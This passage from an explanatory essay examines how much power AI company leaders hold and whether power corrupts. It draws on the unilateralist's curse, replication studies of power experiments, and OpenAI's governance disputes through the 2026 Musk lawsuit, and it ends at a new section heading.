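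Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can each act independently should treat their own optimism as a warning. A developer who alone thinks a step is safe should ask what the others have noticed. In one of their examples, the only person able to act should do so whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but if four people can each act, each should wait until the estimate is about as large as the typical error in such estimates. People can also decide together, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar the following February settled on guidelines.

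A vote among AI company leaders would be less reassuring, because people who think AGI is too dangerous to build don't usually found companies to build it. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to those able to act may leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. They also consider giving a vote to all those affected by the decision, which in this case would mean everyone in the world.

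*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, historically, acting alone has usually been beneficial. It points to the many reformers and scientists who did good by defying the majority, and to Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

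The same arithmetic counts against giving too many people a veto. If five regulators could each block a safe and useful drug, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, patients would have a 41% chance of losing it. The unilateralist's curse is a reason for developers and the public to decide jointly, but not for letting any single objector stop the work.

### Did anyone agree to this?

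Even a leader who judged the risk perfectly might have no right to impose it on other people. Torres (2026) makes this complaint in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accusing AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Tristan Harris, who campaigns against harmful technology, has said that about six people are deciding the future of eight billion. Daily Maverick quotes his claim that leading figures at AI companies privately expect an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to accept those odds. Harris doesn't name these people, so outsiders can't check the numbers.

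Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, argues that a legitimate democratic process would start by asking the public whether to build AGI at all. Anthropic and a nonprofit once invited around 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution. Lovely compares this to market research, because people could suggest changes to the product but not say whether it should exist.

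One reply is that waiting also affects people who never agreed to it, such as the fatally ill, who would face a slower search for a cure. Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. This is a good reason to give sick people a say themselves, rather than let a healthy billionaire speak for them.

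Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same problem. A patient with heart disease may accept a dangerous operation because the life at stake is their own. A surgeon who operated without asking would do serious wrong, even if the odds were good. Building superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once, including people who feel well and would refuse.

Another reply is that citizens of democracies already have a say through their governments, which could restrict AI and have mostly chosen not to. Inventors have never needed a referendum, and a vote in one country wouldn't bind developers in another. These points have some merit, but they would be more convincing if companies that claim the public's silent consent stayed out of the politics of AI regulation.

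How people would vote is also uncertain. Lovely writes that no public would choose to build a technology designed to replace its labour, but he cites no poll. Voters might answer differently if the question mentioned a cure for Alzheimer's. Steven Boykey Sidley, who wrote the Daily Maverick column and wants a vote, admits he has no idea what to put on the ballot paper.

### Cures in exchange for control

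In November 2026, AI company leaders began to argue about how much control people should give up. Altman said that if curing cancer means losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", AI companies are making "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. He had already mocked the idea in August, in a podcast described in The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, where he imagined AI companies addressing the public as "dear peasants" and promising them gifts.

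On November 25 the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. It also described a company slide revealed in a lawsuit. Lovely attributes the slide to Kaplan and says it included a question about Anthropic's vision for "a better world (utopia ruled by god in a box)". The phrase is several years old and appears in brackets inside a question, and it could have been a plan, a joke or a prompt for discussion. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that the underlying view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though some expect a handover without welcoming it.

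Amodei answered the same day in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI, though he is often happy to let AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

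The distinction explains some of his earlier remarks better than others. The Straits Times reported that, in a February interview with *The New York Times*, he favoured handing over to AI the cases where lives and safety are at stake. He could have meant letting it carry out a medical or driving task. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. That is harder to describe as automating a task, though predicting it doesn't mean he recommended it.

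His critics had commercial reasons to join in, since Anthropic had just completed a record stock market listing and OpenAI competes with it for customers. Their slogan about keeping humans in charge of AI also leaves open which humans would be in charge. A chief executive could refuse to give an AI any authority and still keep all the important decisions for himself. Altman has said it would be "absolutely unacceptable" for one laboratory to hold the most powerful models and decide who may use them, according to UNIAN, and Amodei has warned against AI companies seizing power.

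Amodei's principle would also defeat the claim that whatever slows a company does harm, because it puts legitimacy ahead of speed. He has not always applied it that way. In a February podcast interview quoted by Lovely, Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have a say in Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do this today "because the legislative process is so slow". In September he told CBS that he could imagine a group of democratic governments sharing oversight of Anthropic's technology, and that arranging it would be "the work of years", though he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

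## Does holding power change the person who holds it?

A leader may be right that his company is more careful than its rivals, but this may no longer be true in ten years if running the company changes him. The historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Psychologists have tested this since at least the 1970s, usually by giving students a little power and watching what they do with it. Other researchers could not reproduce some of the well-known results. The best remaining evidence is that people with more power take more for themselves, though this may be because power gives them more to take.

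### Managers and their workers

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis put 28 business students in charge of workers on a simulated task. Half could raise or cut the workers' pay or transfer them, and the other half could only persuade. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, recounts that the managers with these powers relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence workers. They also rated their workers lower and were less likely to think the workers made an effort of their own accord. 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the managers without these powers.

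Managers who could offer a pay rise unsurprisingly did so. Their low opinion of the workers is more interesting. A manager who has just threatened to cut someone's pay can easily attribute good work to the threat rather than to the worker. But each group had only 14 managers, so 35% and 79% represent five and eleven people.

MacLellan looked for a replication of Kipnis's result and asked nine experts, none of whom knew of one. His own attempt had only seven participants. He reported that they used their powers in two of 28 messages, but he counted only threats, and everyone who could offer a raise did. The result therefore remains largely untested.

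### Imagining power

In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to recall a time when they had power over somebody, and others to recall a time when somebody had power over them. Each person then drew a letter E on their forehead. About 33% of the first group drew an E that looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the second. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at taking another person's point of view.

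Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the test in person and online. They found an odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 means no effect, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33. The odds ratio calculated from Galinsky's percentages is about 3.6.

Another of Galinsky's experiments was about whether a colleague would notice sarcasm in an email. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by a large project called Many Labs 3, and records that attempt as a failure too. In the original, the powerful and powerless groups differed by 0.77 standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally vary. With almost 3,000 participants, Many Labs 3 found a difference of 0.03. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications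 of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, likewise found that feeling powerful had little or no effect on how well people played golf.

These failures are evidence against the idea that briefly remembering having power changes how people think. They are weaker evidence about people who have held power for years.

### Leaders who could pay themselves

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave students power over real money. For their first experiment, they recruited 478 people at a Swiss business school and picked 162 leaders at random. Each leader had either one follower or three, and chose how to divide the pay. The leader could leave the split unchanged, give up 10 points so that followers gained, or take an extra 50 points at a total cost to followers of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 points and cost their followers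 180.

The researchers estimated how likely leaders were to make a selfish choice:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, participants first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% recommended the selfish option. The researchers then made 168 of them leaders for 15 rounds. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and after ten they also received the more lucrative option. Among leaders who had not recommended the selfish option, 47% of those with less power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. The standardised effect of power on the growth in selfish choices was 0.54 in the simplest model and 0.30 after controlling for personality, hormones and other differences.

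Bendahan and colleagues interpret this as corruption, arguing that power makes it less uncomfortable to break a social norm. A simpler explanation is that the payoffs changed. When a leader with one follower took the extra 50 points, that follower lost 60. With three followers, each lost only 20, so leaders may have felt that they were hurting nobody very much. The fourth option also tripled the reward for selfishness. In the second experiment, selfish choices rose only slightly when leaders received more followers, which could have been chance, but rose sharply when the fourth option appeared. The same people might have chosen selfishly from the start if the reward had been large enough.

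Power's effect still varied among leaders, and was more than twice as strong in those with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a related experiment with 206 people, half of whom learned they would be "boss" of a group task. The researchers concluded that power can make people feel more entitled, and that this leads them to misuse it.

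### Does good character protect people?

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues found in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) that power can make some people less selfish. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, they measured participants' moral identity, meaning how much being a moral person mattered to their sense of self. People with a strong moral identity became less likely to act in their own interest when they felt powerful, while those with a weak one became more likely to do so. The researchers' explanation is that power made the first group notice moral questions more and the second group notice them less.

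Honesty did not work in the same way, though Bendahan and colleagues had expected it to. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices at the start, but extra power affected them about as much as it affected everyone else. The two results don't quite contradict each other, because honesty differs from moral identity, and feeling powerful differs from having a larger sum to take. Given both results, relying on a leader's good character is risky, even if outsiders could measure it.

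Loyalty to a group may also help. *The interplay between social identification and social power within groups* reports that leaders who identify strongly with their group feel more responsible for it. But a company founder could identify with the company and its staff, and most of the people a new model might harm are outside that group.

### Moral licensing

Good deeds could also lead people to behave worse afterward, as if they had earned some credit. This tendency is called moral licensing. In a set of experiments from 2001, people who had just rejected prejudiced statements were more likely to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision. Moral licensing might also affect a billionaire who has promised to give away a fortune.

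Early meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found a licensing effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for journals' preference for positive results and got either 0.18 or slightly below zero, depending on the method. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 217 results from about 31,000 people. They found reliable licensing only in experiments that measured bad acts, such as cheating, and not in those that measured whether people did less good. The effect on bad acts was 0.25 standard deviations, which means that about 57% of the time, a person who had just done something good would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who had not, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

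In *Moral Licensing* (2024), Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues had researchers repeat a random selection of the original experiments online, with samples two and a half times as large. Of the 25 findings they tested, two showed licensing, five showed the opposite and 18 showed neither. In the originals, 73% had shown licensing.

Their participants were alone at a computer, which may have affected the result. In a meta-analysis of 115 experiments, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) corrected for publication bias and estimated the effect at 0.51 when other people were watching and at zero when nobody was. They suggest that people use good deeds to earn a good reputation, then behave slightly worse because they expect others to forgive them.

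AI company leaders make their pledges in public, so they are closer to the group that showed an effect. But the good deeds and lapses in these experiments were small, and nobody has tested whether a promise to cure cancer makes someone more willing to mislead a board. Donnelly and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that good deeds that require a sacrifice lead to more good behaviour, while those that require none lead to licensing. On that evidence, the donations Amodei made as a student should worry people less than a pledge that nobody has yet had to honour.

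### Noble-cause corruption

People who study policing call it noble-cause corruption when officers break the rules to achieve something good, for example by lying in court to convict a man they are sure is guilty. This differs from moral licensing because the bad act is a means to the good end, so the person may see nothing to excuse.

In 1991 an English court freed six men who had spent 16 years in prison for the Birmingham pub bombings, after new evidence that the police had fabricated part of the case. The bombs had killed 21 people, which gave the officers an obvious reason to want convictions. Cases like this show that police officers break rules to get convictions, but not how often they do it for a noble cause. Officers also gain credit and promotion from convictions, so even a full inquiry may not establish why they lied. Most of the evidence on noble-cause rule-breaking comes from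 cases like this, and there is no effect size to compare with the one for moral licensing.

Business has similar cases. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, quotes Andy Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. "I thought I was doing a good thing," he said of helping the company meet its targets. He said this only after his conviction, and he had also made millions of dollars from partnerships that did business with Enron.

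Noble-cause corruption is the danger that fits AI company leaders best, because some of them argue that escaping checks would save lives. The experiments on power barely test for it. A student who takes 50 points from a stranger is being greedy, but a leader who hides a failed safety test to get a cure out sooner may gain nothing personally. A strong moral identity might restrain the student but encourage the leader. *Power Moral Clarity and Punishment in the Workplace* (2015) proposes that people who feel powerful see right and wrong more starkly and therefore punish others more severely. A leader who has become surer of his own judgement in this way may also see less need for anyone to check it.

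### Three routes to the same conduct

If powerful people behave badly, power may have changed them. But people who want power may also be more likely to get it, or the job may reward bad behaviour whoever does it. These explanations make different predictions about what happens when a company replaces its leader:

| Explanation | What the new leader does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Change: power alters people | Behaves better at first, then gets worse | Limits on how long anyone leads |
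| Selection: power-seekers rise | Resembles the old leader if chosen in the same way | A different way of choosing leaders |
| Reward: the job pays for certain acts | Soon behaves like the old leader | Different incentives, or rules that others enforce |

Bendahan and colleagues chose leaders at random, so their results can't be explained by corrupt people being more likely to gain power. The results support some mixture of power changing people and power giving them more to gain from corruption. Corruption rose sharply when the lucrative option became available, which suggests that the larger reward accounts for much of the effect.

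There is also some evidence for selection. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, and many people took this as proof that power corrupts anyone. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* objects that the volunteers did not represent the full range of human personality. In 2007, Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed two versions of an advertisement for volunteers, only one of which mentioned prison life. The people who answered the prison version were more aggressive and narcissistic, and less empathetic, than those who answered the other.

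Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* reports a German study in which 76 people imprisoned for high-level white-collar crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers. This is weaker evidence because it doesn't compare managers with everybody else.

Workplace surveys can't separate the three explanations either. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) describes three studies of people in Polish and American organisations. People with more power over others tended to be more aggressive and exploitative, while those with more control over their own lives tended to be less so. Power may have made people aggressive, or aggressive people may have been more likely to be promoted.

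Sound field evidence on chief executives mostly concerns whether it matters who is in charge, not whether power changes them. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed executives who moved between large American companies and found that they took some of their borrowing and investing habits with them. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied countries whose leaders had died of illness or in accidents. Economic growth changed noticeably after autocrats died, but much less after the deaths of leaders who faced more constraints. If the same holds for companies, replacing a leader matters most where few people can overrule that leader.

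Leadership changes at the AI companies are hard to interpret in the same way. When Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind, he stayed as chair, and Pichai remained in charge of Google. If the laboratory now behaves as it did before, the reason could be the job itself, Pichai's influence or Hassabis's continuing influence.

### From students to chief executives

The leaders in the second Swiss experiment were 21 years old on average and earned about $59. They made their choices anonymously in a single session, and their followers could not object, resign or dismiss them. A chief executive is older, has held power for years and makes decisions worth billions of dollars, often in front of journalists, investors and a board.

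Some of these differences should make chief executives behave better. Selfishness grew more slowly among the experiment's older participants, but nearly all the participants were students, so this is weak evidence about people of 50. Public scrutiny also gives a chief executive more to lose. But the rewards are far larger, and years in charge allow more time for gradual change than an hour in a laboratory. The experiment's percentages therefore can't be used to predict how often a chief executive will abuse power.

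The pattern may apply to AI companies better than the exact numbers do. Leaders were more willing to take money when the loss was spread over more people, and an AI company's decisions can affect hundreds of millions of users, each only slightly. The students knew exactly how much each choice would cost their followers, whereas a chief executive who releases a model early usually doesn't know whom it will harm, and so can more easily believe that it will harm nobody.

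## What did OpenAI's founders do when they had to settle who was in control?

OpenAI's founders argued in 2017 about who would control AGI, and lawsuits have since made public their emails and parts of a private journal. These documents give some evidence of how people behave when control of AGI is at stake, which laboratory games can't show.

At first, OpenAI's founders worried about someone else controlling AGI. In December 2015, Musk, Altman, Brockman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit so that Google would not be alone in building it. In February 2016, Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be terrible if DeepMind won because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He probably meant Hassabis's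 mind, since Musk's colleagues later wrote that he feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

### A nonprofit to rival Google

Altman had proposed the project to Musk in May 2015. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The race argument therefore predates the company. Altman wanted a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world, and the people who built it to be paid like employees of a successful start-up. He added that they would "aggressively support all regulation".

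In a June 2015 email to Musk, Sam Altman suggested five people to govern the planned AI lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology "for the good of the world", and when it wasn't obvious what that required, the five of them would decide. Musk agreed to everything. That board never met, but the proposal shows that the founders, who wanted to prevent control by one person, considered control by five wealthy men from the technology industry a reasonable alternative.

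Altman also planned to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. Musk already doubted the structure, and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it.

The founders announced $1 billion in funding commitments, and Musk privately offered to cover whatever others did not provide. Fortune (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

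### The talks of 2017

That was far too little for what the founders came to want. In 2017, while training a program to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's researchers found that they needed much more computing power than they had expected. In July, when OpenAI had 55 employees, Sutskever told Musk that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Ten billion dollars was about 75 times what donors ever gave. Sutskever also thought that in as little as four years, researchers might start an experiment in the evening and have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI".

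By late summer the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company, which could sell shares to investors, but they disagreed about who would run it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the shares, and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. A message from Shivon Zilis, who carried proposals between Musk and the others, puts the stake he wanted at 50–60%.

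In September, Musk proposed a board that he would control only at first. He would appoint four directors, and the other three founders would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", he wrote, "but this will change quickly". The board would grow to about 12 or 16 members, and at 16 his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. He thought the founders should probably lose if everybody else on such a board opposed them.

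But Musk's plan would have reduced his power only if he still wanted that when the time came to expand the board. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Once Musk had filled his four seats out of seven, his appointees could have kept the board from growing and preserved their majority for as long as he liked.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted anyway. According to Local News Matters, they had themselves proposed giving Musk a bare majority of the shares and themselves 11% each. Zilis wrote in her notes from late August that they could live with Musk having almost full control for two or three years, but they insisted on a firm guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI afterwards. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

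On September 20 Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had persuaded them that it mattered to him a great deal. For example, he insisted on being chief executive, although he said he hated the job. They feared that he would keep control as AGI came closer, even if he didn't intend to now. They didn't want a structure that would let him become a dictator.

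They were uneasy about Altman as well. They wrote that he kept changing his reasons for wanting the chief executive's title, and they asked him: "Is AGI truly your primary motivation? How does it connect to your political goals?" They also admitted that they had failed to press Musk about control because they were thinking about what their shares might be worth in two or three years.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could leave or continue as a nonprofit, but he would not fund OpenAI without a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. The next morning Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

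The email is unusual because the founders who wrote it judged the structure of control as well as Musk himself. They argued that nobody should have to rely on his intentions, which might change, when they could choose a structure that made this unnecessary. They didn't accuse him of planning a dictatorship, and the same reasoning applied to anyone else who might run OpenAI, including Altman.

### Brockman's journal

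Brockman kept a journal during these months, and Musk's lawyers later obtained it. In one entry, quoted by Sherwood News, he asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose, and called this their only chance to get away from him. Then he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" News reports disagree about the entry's date, but most place it in August or September 2017. Brockman told a court in 2026 that he had meant a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. The entry is good evidence that he wanted to be rich, but he was also worrying about Musk's control when he wrote it, so it doesn't show that money was all he wanted.

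By November 2017, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote in an entry that month that they could not say they were committed, because if they turned it into a for-profit "b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited this passage in January 2026 when she sent Musk's lawsuit to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she also cited a September 2017 email in which Zilis told Musk that Brockman would like to keep the nonprofit structure.

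OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accuses Musk of cherry-picking. It says the commitment Musk wanted included two more board seats for himself, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit one another's staff. Brockman and Sutskever never accepted these terms. On OpenAI's reading, Brockman was explaining why he should not make a promise he might break, so the passage would be a refusal to lie.

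That is a fair reading of the sentence, but other lines are harder to explain. Brockman predicted that Musk would say they "weren't honest with him" about wanting a for-profit company without him, and admitted that Musk would be right. OpenAI replies that Musk and his staff knew what the others preferred. Brockman also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt".

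Sixteen months later, OpenAI created a for-profit company without Musk. He had resigned in February 2018, after failing to persuade the others to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. That December, he told them that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI also says that it offered him shares in the new company more than once and that he declined.

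### A limit on profits

Brockman was still defending the nonprofit in January 2018, when he wrote to Musk, "Try our best to remain a non-profit," and explained that OpenAI's duty should be to humanity. The founders considered selling a cryptocurrency to raise money, but members of the safety team objected and Musk thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

In March 2019 they settled on a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit, whose board stayed in charge. Investors could earn only a limited return, up to 100 times their money for those in the first round, and anything beyond the limit would go to the nonprofit. In a 2022 text message to Musk, Altman said he had seen no other way to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". He pointed out that the board could even cancel everyone's shares if safety required it.

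Formally, this addressed the concern in the September 2017 email, because no founder could outvote the board. But the new company also gave hundreds of employees and several large investors, especially Microsoft, a financial reason to care who ran it. Unlike the board of a small charity, OpenAI's board could no longer dismiss its chief executive without significantly affecting other people's wealth.

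### The board removes Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who voted to dismiss him were Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever, who had questioned Altman's motives in 2017, later testified that he had sent the other three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Toner gave an example in 2024, saying that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

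The board had used the power that the founders gave it. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing and signed the letter too. Altman was back in his job within five days. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

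In 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that a company close to AGI would matter more than any one person. Both views now look partly right. Almost all of OpenAI's staff later threatened to leave together, which would have ruined the company, and the threat was enough to overrule the board. But when Sutskever left by himself in May 2024, the company kept growing.

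The employees may have sincerely believed that the board was wrong. It had told them very little about its reasons, and a sudden, unexplained dismissal looks arbitrary even when it isn't. A law firm that OpenAI hired concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the crisis to a loss of trust, not to a disagreement about safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether Altman deserved to go, but it showed that the board could not remove him in practice.

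### The 2025 restructuring

A year later, in December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the nonprofit would own shares in it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, are responsible for protecting charities' assets. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

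The two attorneys general allowed the revised restructuring in October 2025. Their conditions included these:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.
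- The chair of that committee may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more of the foundation's directors had to be independent of it.

The last condition matters because the two boards were almost identical. When the deal closed, Altman and every other foundation director except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board. The power to dismiss the company's directors was therefore held mostly by those same directors.

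| Structure | Who had the last word | Investors' profits |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit (2015) | Its board | None |
| Musk's proposal (2017, rejected) | Musk, at least at first | Unlimited |
| Capped-profit company (2019) | The nonprofit's board | Limited |
| Public benefit corporation (2025) | The foundation's board | Unlimited |

Microsoft received about 27% of the company, slightly more than the foundation did. OpenAI could now offer investors ordinary shares, which helped it prepare for a stock market listing, but it gave up the rule that would have sent the largest profits to the nonprofit.

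### Musk v. OpenAI

By then Musk had sued, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had violated the charitable purpose for which he gave $38 million and had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted the court to reverse the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

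Lawyers doubted from the start that Musk could win. In *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, says that donors generally cannot sue a charity just for later doing something they dislike, and have to show that somebody deceived them when they gave. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that in March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, because she considered it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust.

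The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Several witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. Altman testified that hard work had turned OpenAI into an "extremely large charity" (Fortune, 2026) and that selling it to Tesla would not have suited its mission.

Brockman acknowledged that he had invested no money for his stake of nearly $30 billion. Musk's lawyer reminded him of the journal and asked whether he had given the other $29 billion back to the nonprofit, which he had not. Brockman argued that the nonprofit's own stake had grown to as much as $200 billion, so it could do far more good than before. Two law professors who testified for OpenAI, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, also saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company and said it had created value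 for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Musk was poorly placed to bring this complaint, because he had wanted a for-profit OpenAI, had registered a company for that purpose in September 2017, and now owned a competitor. The evidence included messages in which he and Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. One of his expert witnesses, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, testified that the race to AGI could make safety a secondary concern, and agreed under questioning that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was trying to build AGI.

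On May 18 the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had filed his federal case in August 2024, and the time limit for claiming breach of charitable trust was three years, so he could not rely on harm from before August 2021. The cut-off dates for his other claims were August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and said there was substantial evidence for it.

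The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reproduces the verdict form, which shows that they answered only the questions about time limits. Time limits on lawsuits are useful because memories fade and people need to be able to rely on old decisions. But they fit badly with a change that takes a decade, since each step may look too small to sue over until it is too late.

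Musk announced an appeal but had not yet filed one, contrary to some headlines. He first needed the judge's permission because other parts of the lawsuit were unfinished. On May 19 he asked her for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By mid-August she had not issued one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition were still open, as were OpenAI's counterclaims, and the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle everything. If an appeal goes ahead, the higher court won't have to defer to the jury's view, because advisory verdicts have "no standing" there, according to a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026).

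### OpenAI's defence, and what it leaves out

OpenAI says its mission never changed. By its account, it set out to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, learned that this would cost billions, and found a way to raise the money while a nonprofit stayed in control. The evidence for the financial part is strong. Musk agreed at the time that billions were needed, and donors had given roughly $135 million. By the end of 2025, the foundation's stake was worth about a thousand times that amount.

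But OpenAI needed billions only because it wanted to build AGI before Google did. Donors might have been able to fund a smaller laboratory that studied safety or published its research. The founders would probably answer that such a laboratory would not have influenced what Google built, and they may be right. OpenAI can also point out that nobody has sole control of AGI today. Google has several strong competitors, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Former leaders of OpenAI founded the last two after falling out with Altman or his colleagues. This competition is closer to what Musk wanted in 2016 than DeepMind succeeding alone would have been.

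The founders also wanted no single person to control OpenAI. A rich foundation can fund a lot of medical research without making the chief executive any easier to overrule. Brockman and Sutskever had understood this in 2017, when they rejected Musk's terms because good intentions might not last. They then helped build a company whose board had the legal power to dismiss its leader but could not stay in office if it used that power. They had thought carefully about votes and board seats, but much less about what would happen once almost every employee stood to lose money if the leader left.

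The nonprofit did better in 2025 than in 2023. In 2023 its directors had only their own authority, and the people they were supposed to oversee could make them resign. In 2025 the nonprofit kept its formal control after two state officials became involved. Neither OpenAI's employees nor its investors could replace those officials. Brockman had once expected governments to play a larger part. In July 2017 he sent Musk a three-stage plan in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and finally a "government project", with two question marks in place of a date.

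## How much power do AI company leaders hold now, and who can overrule them?

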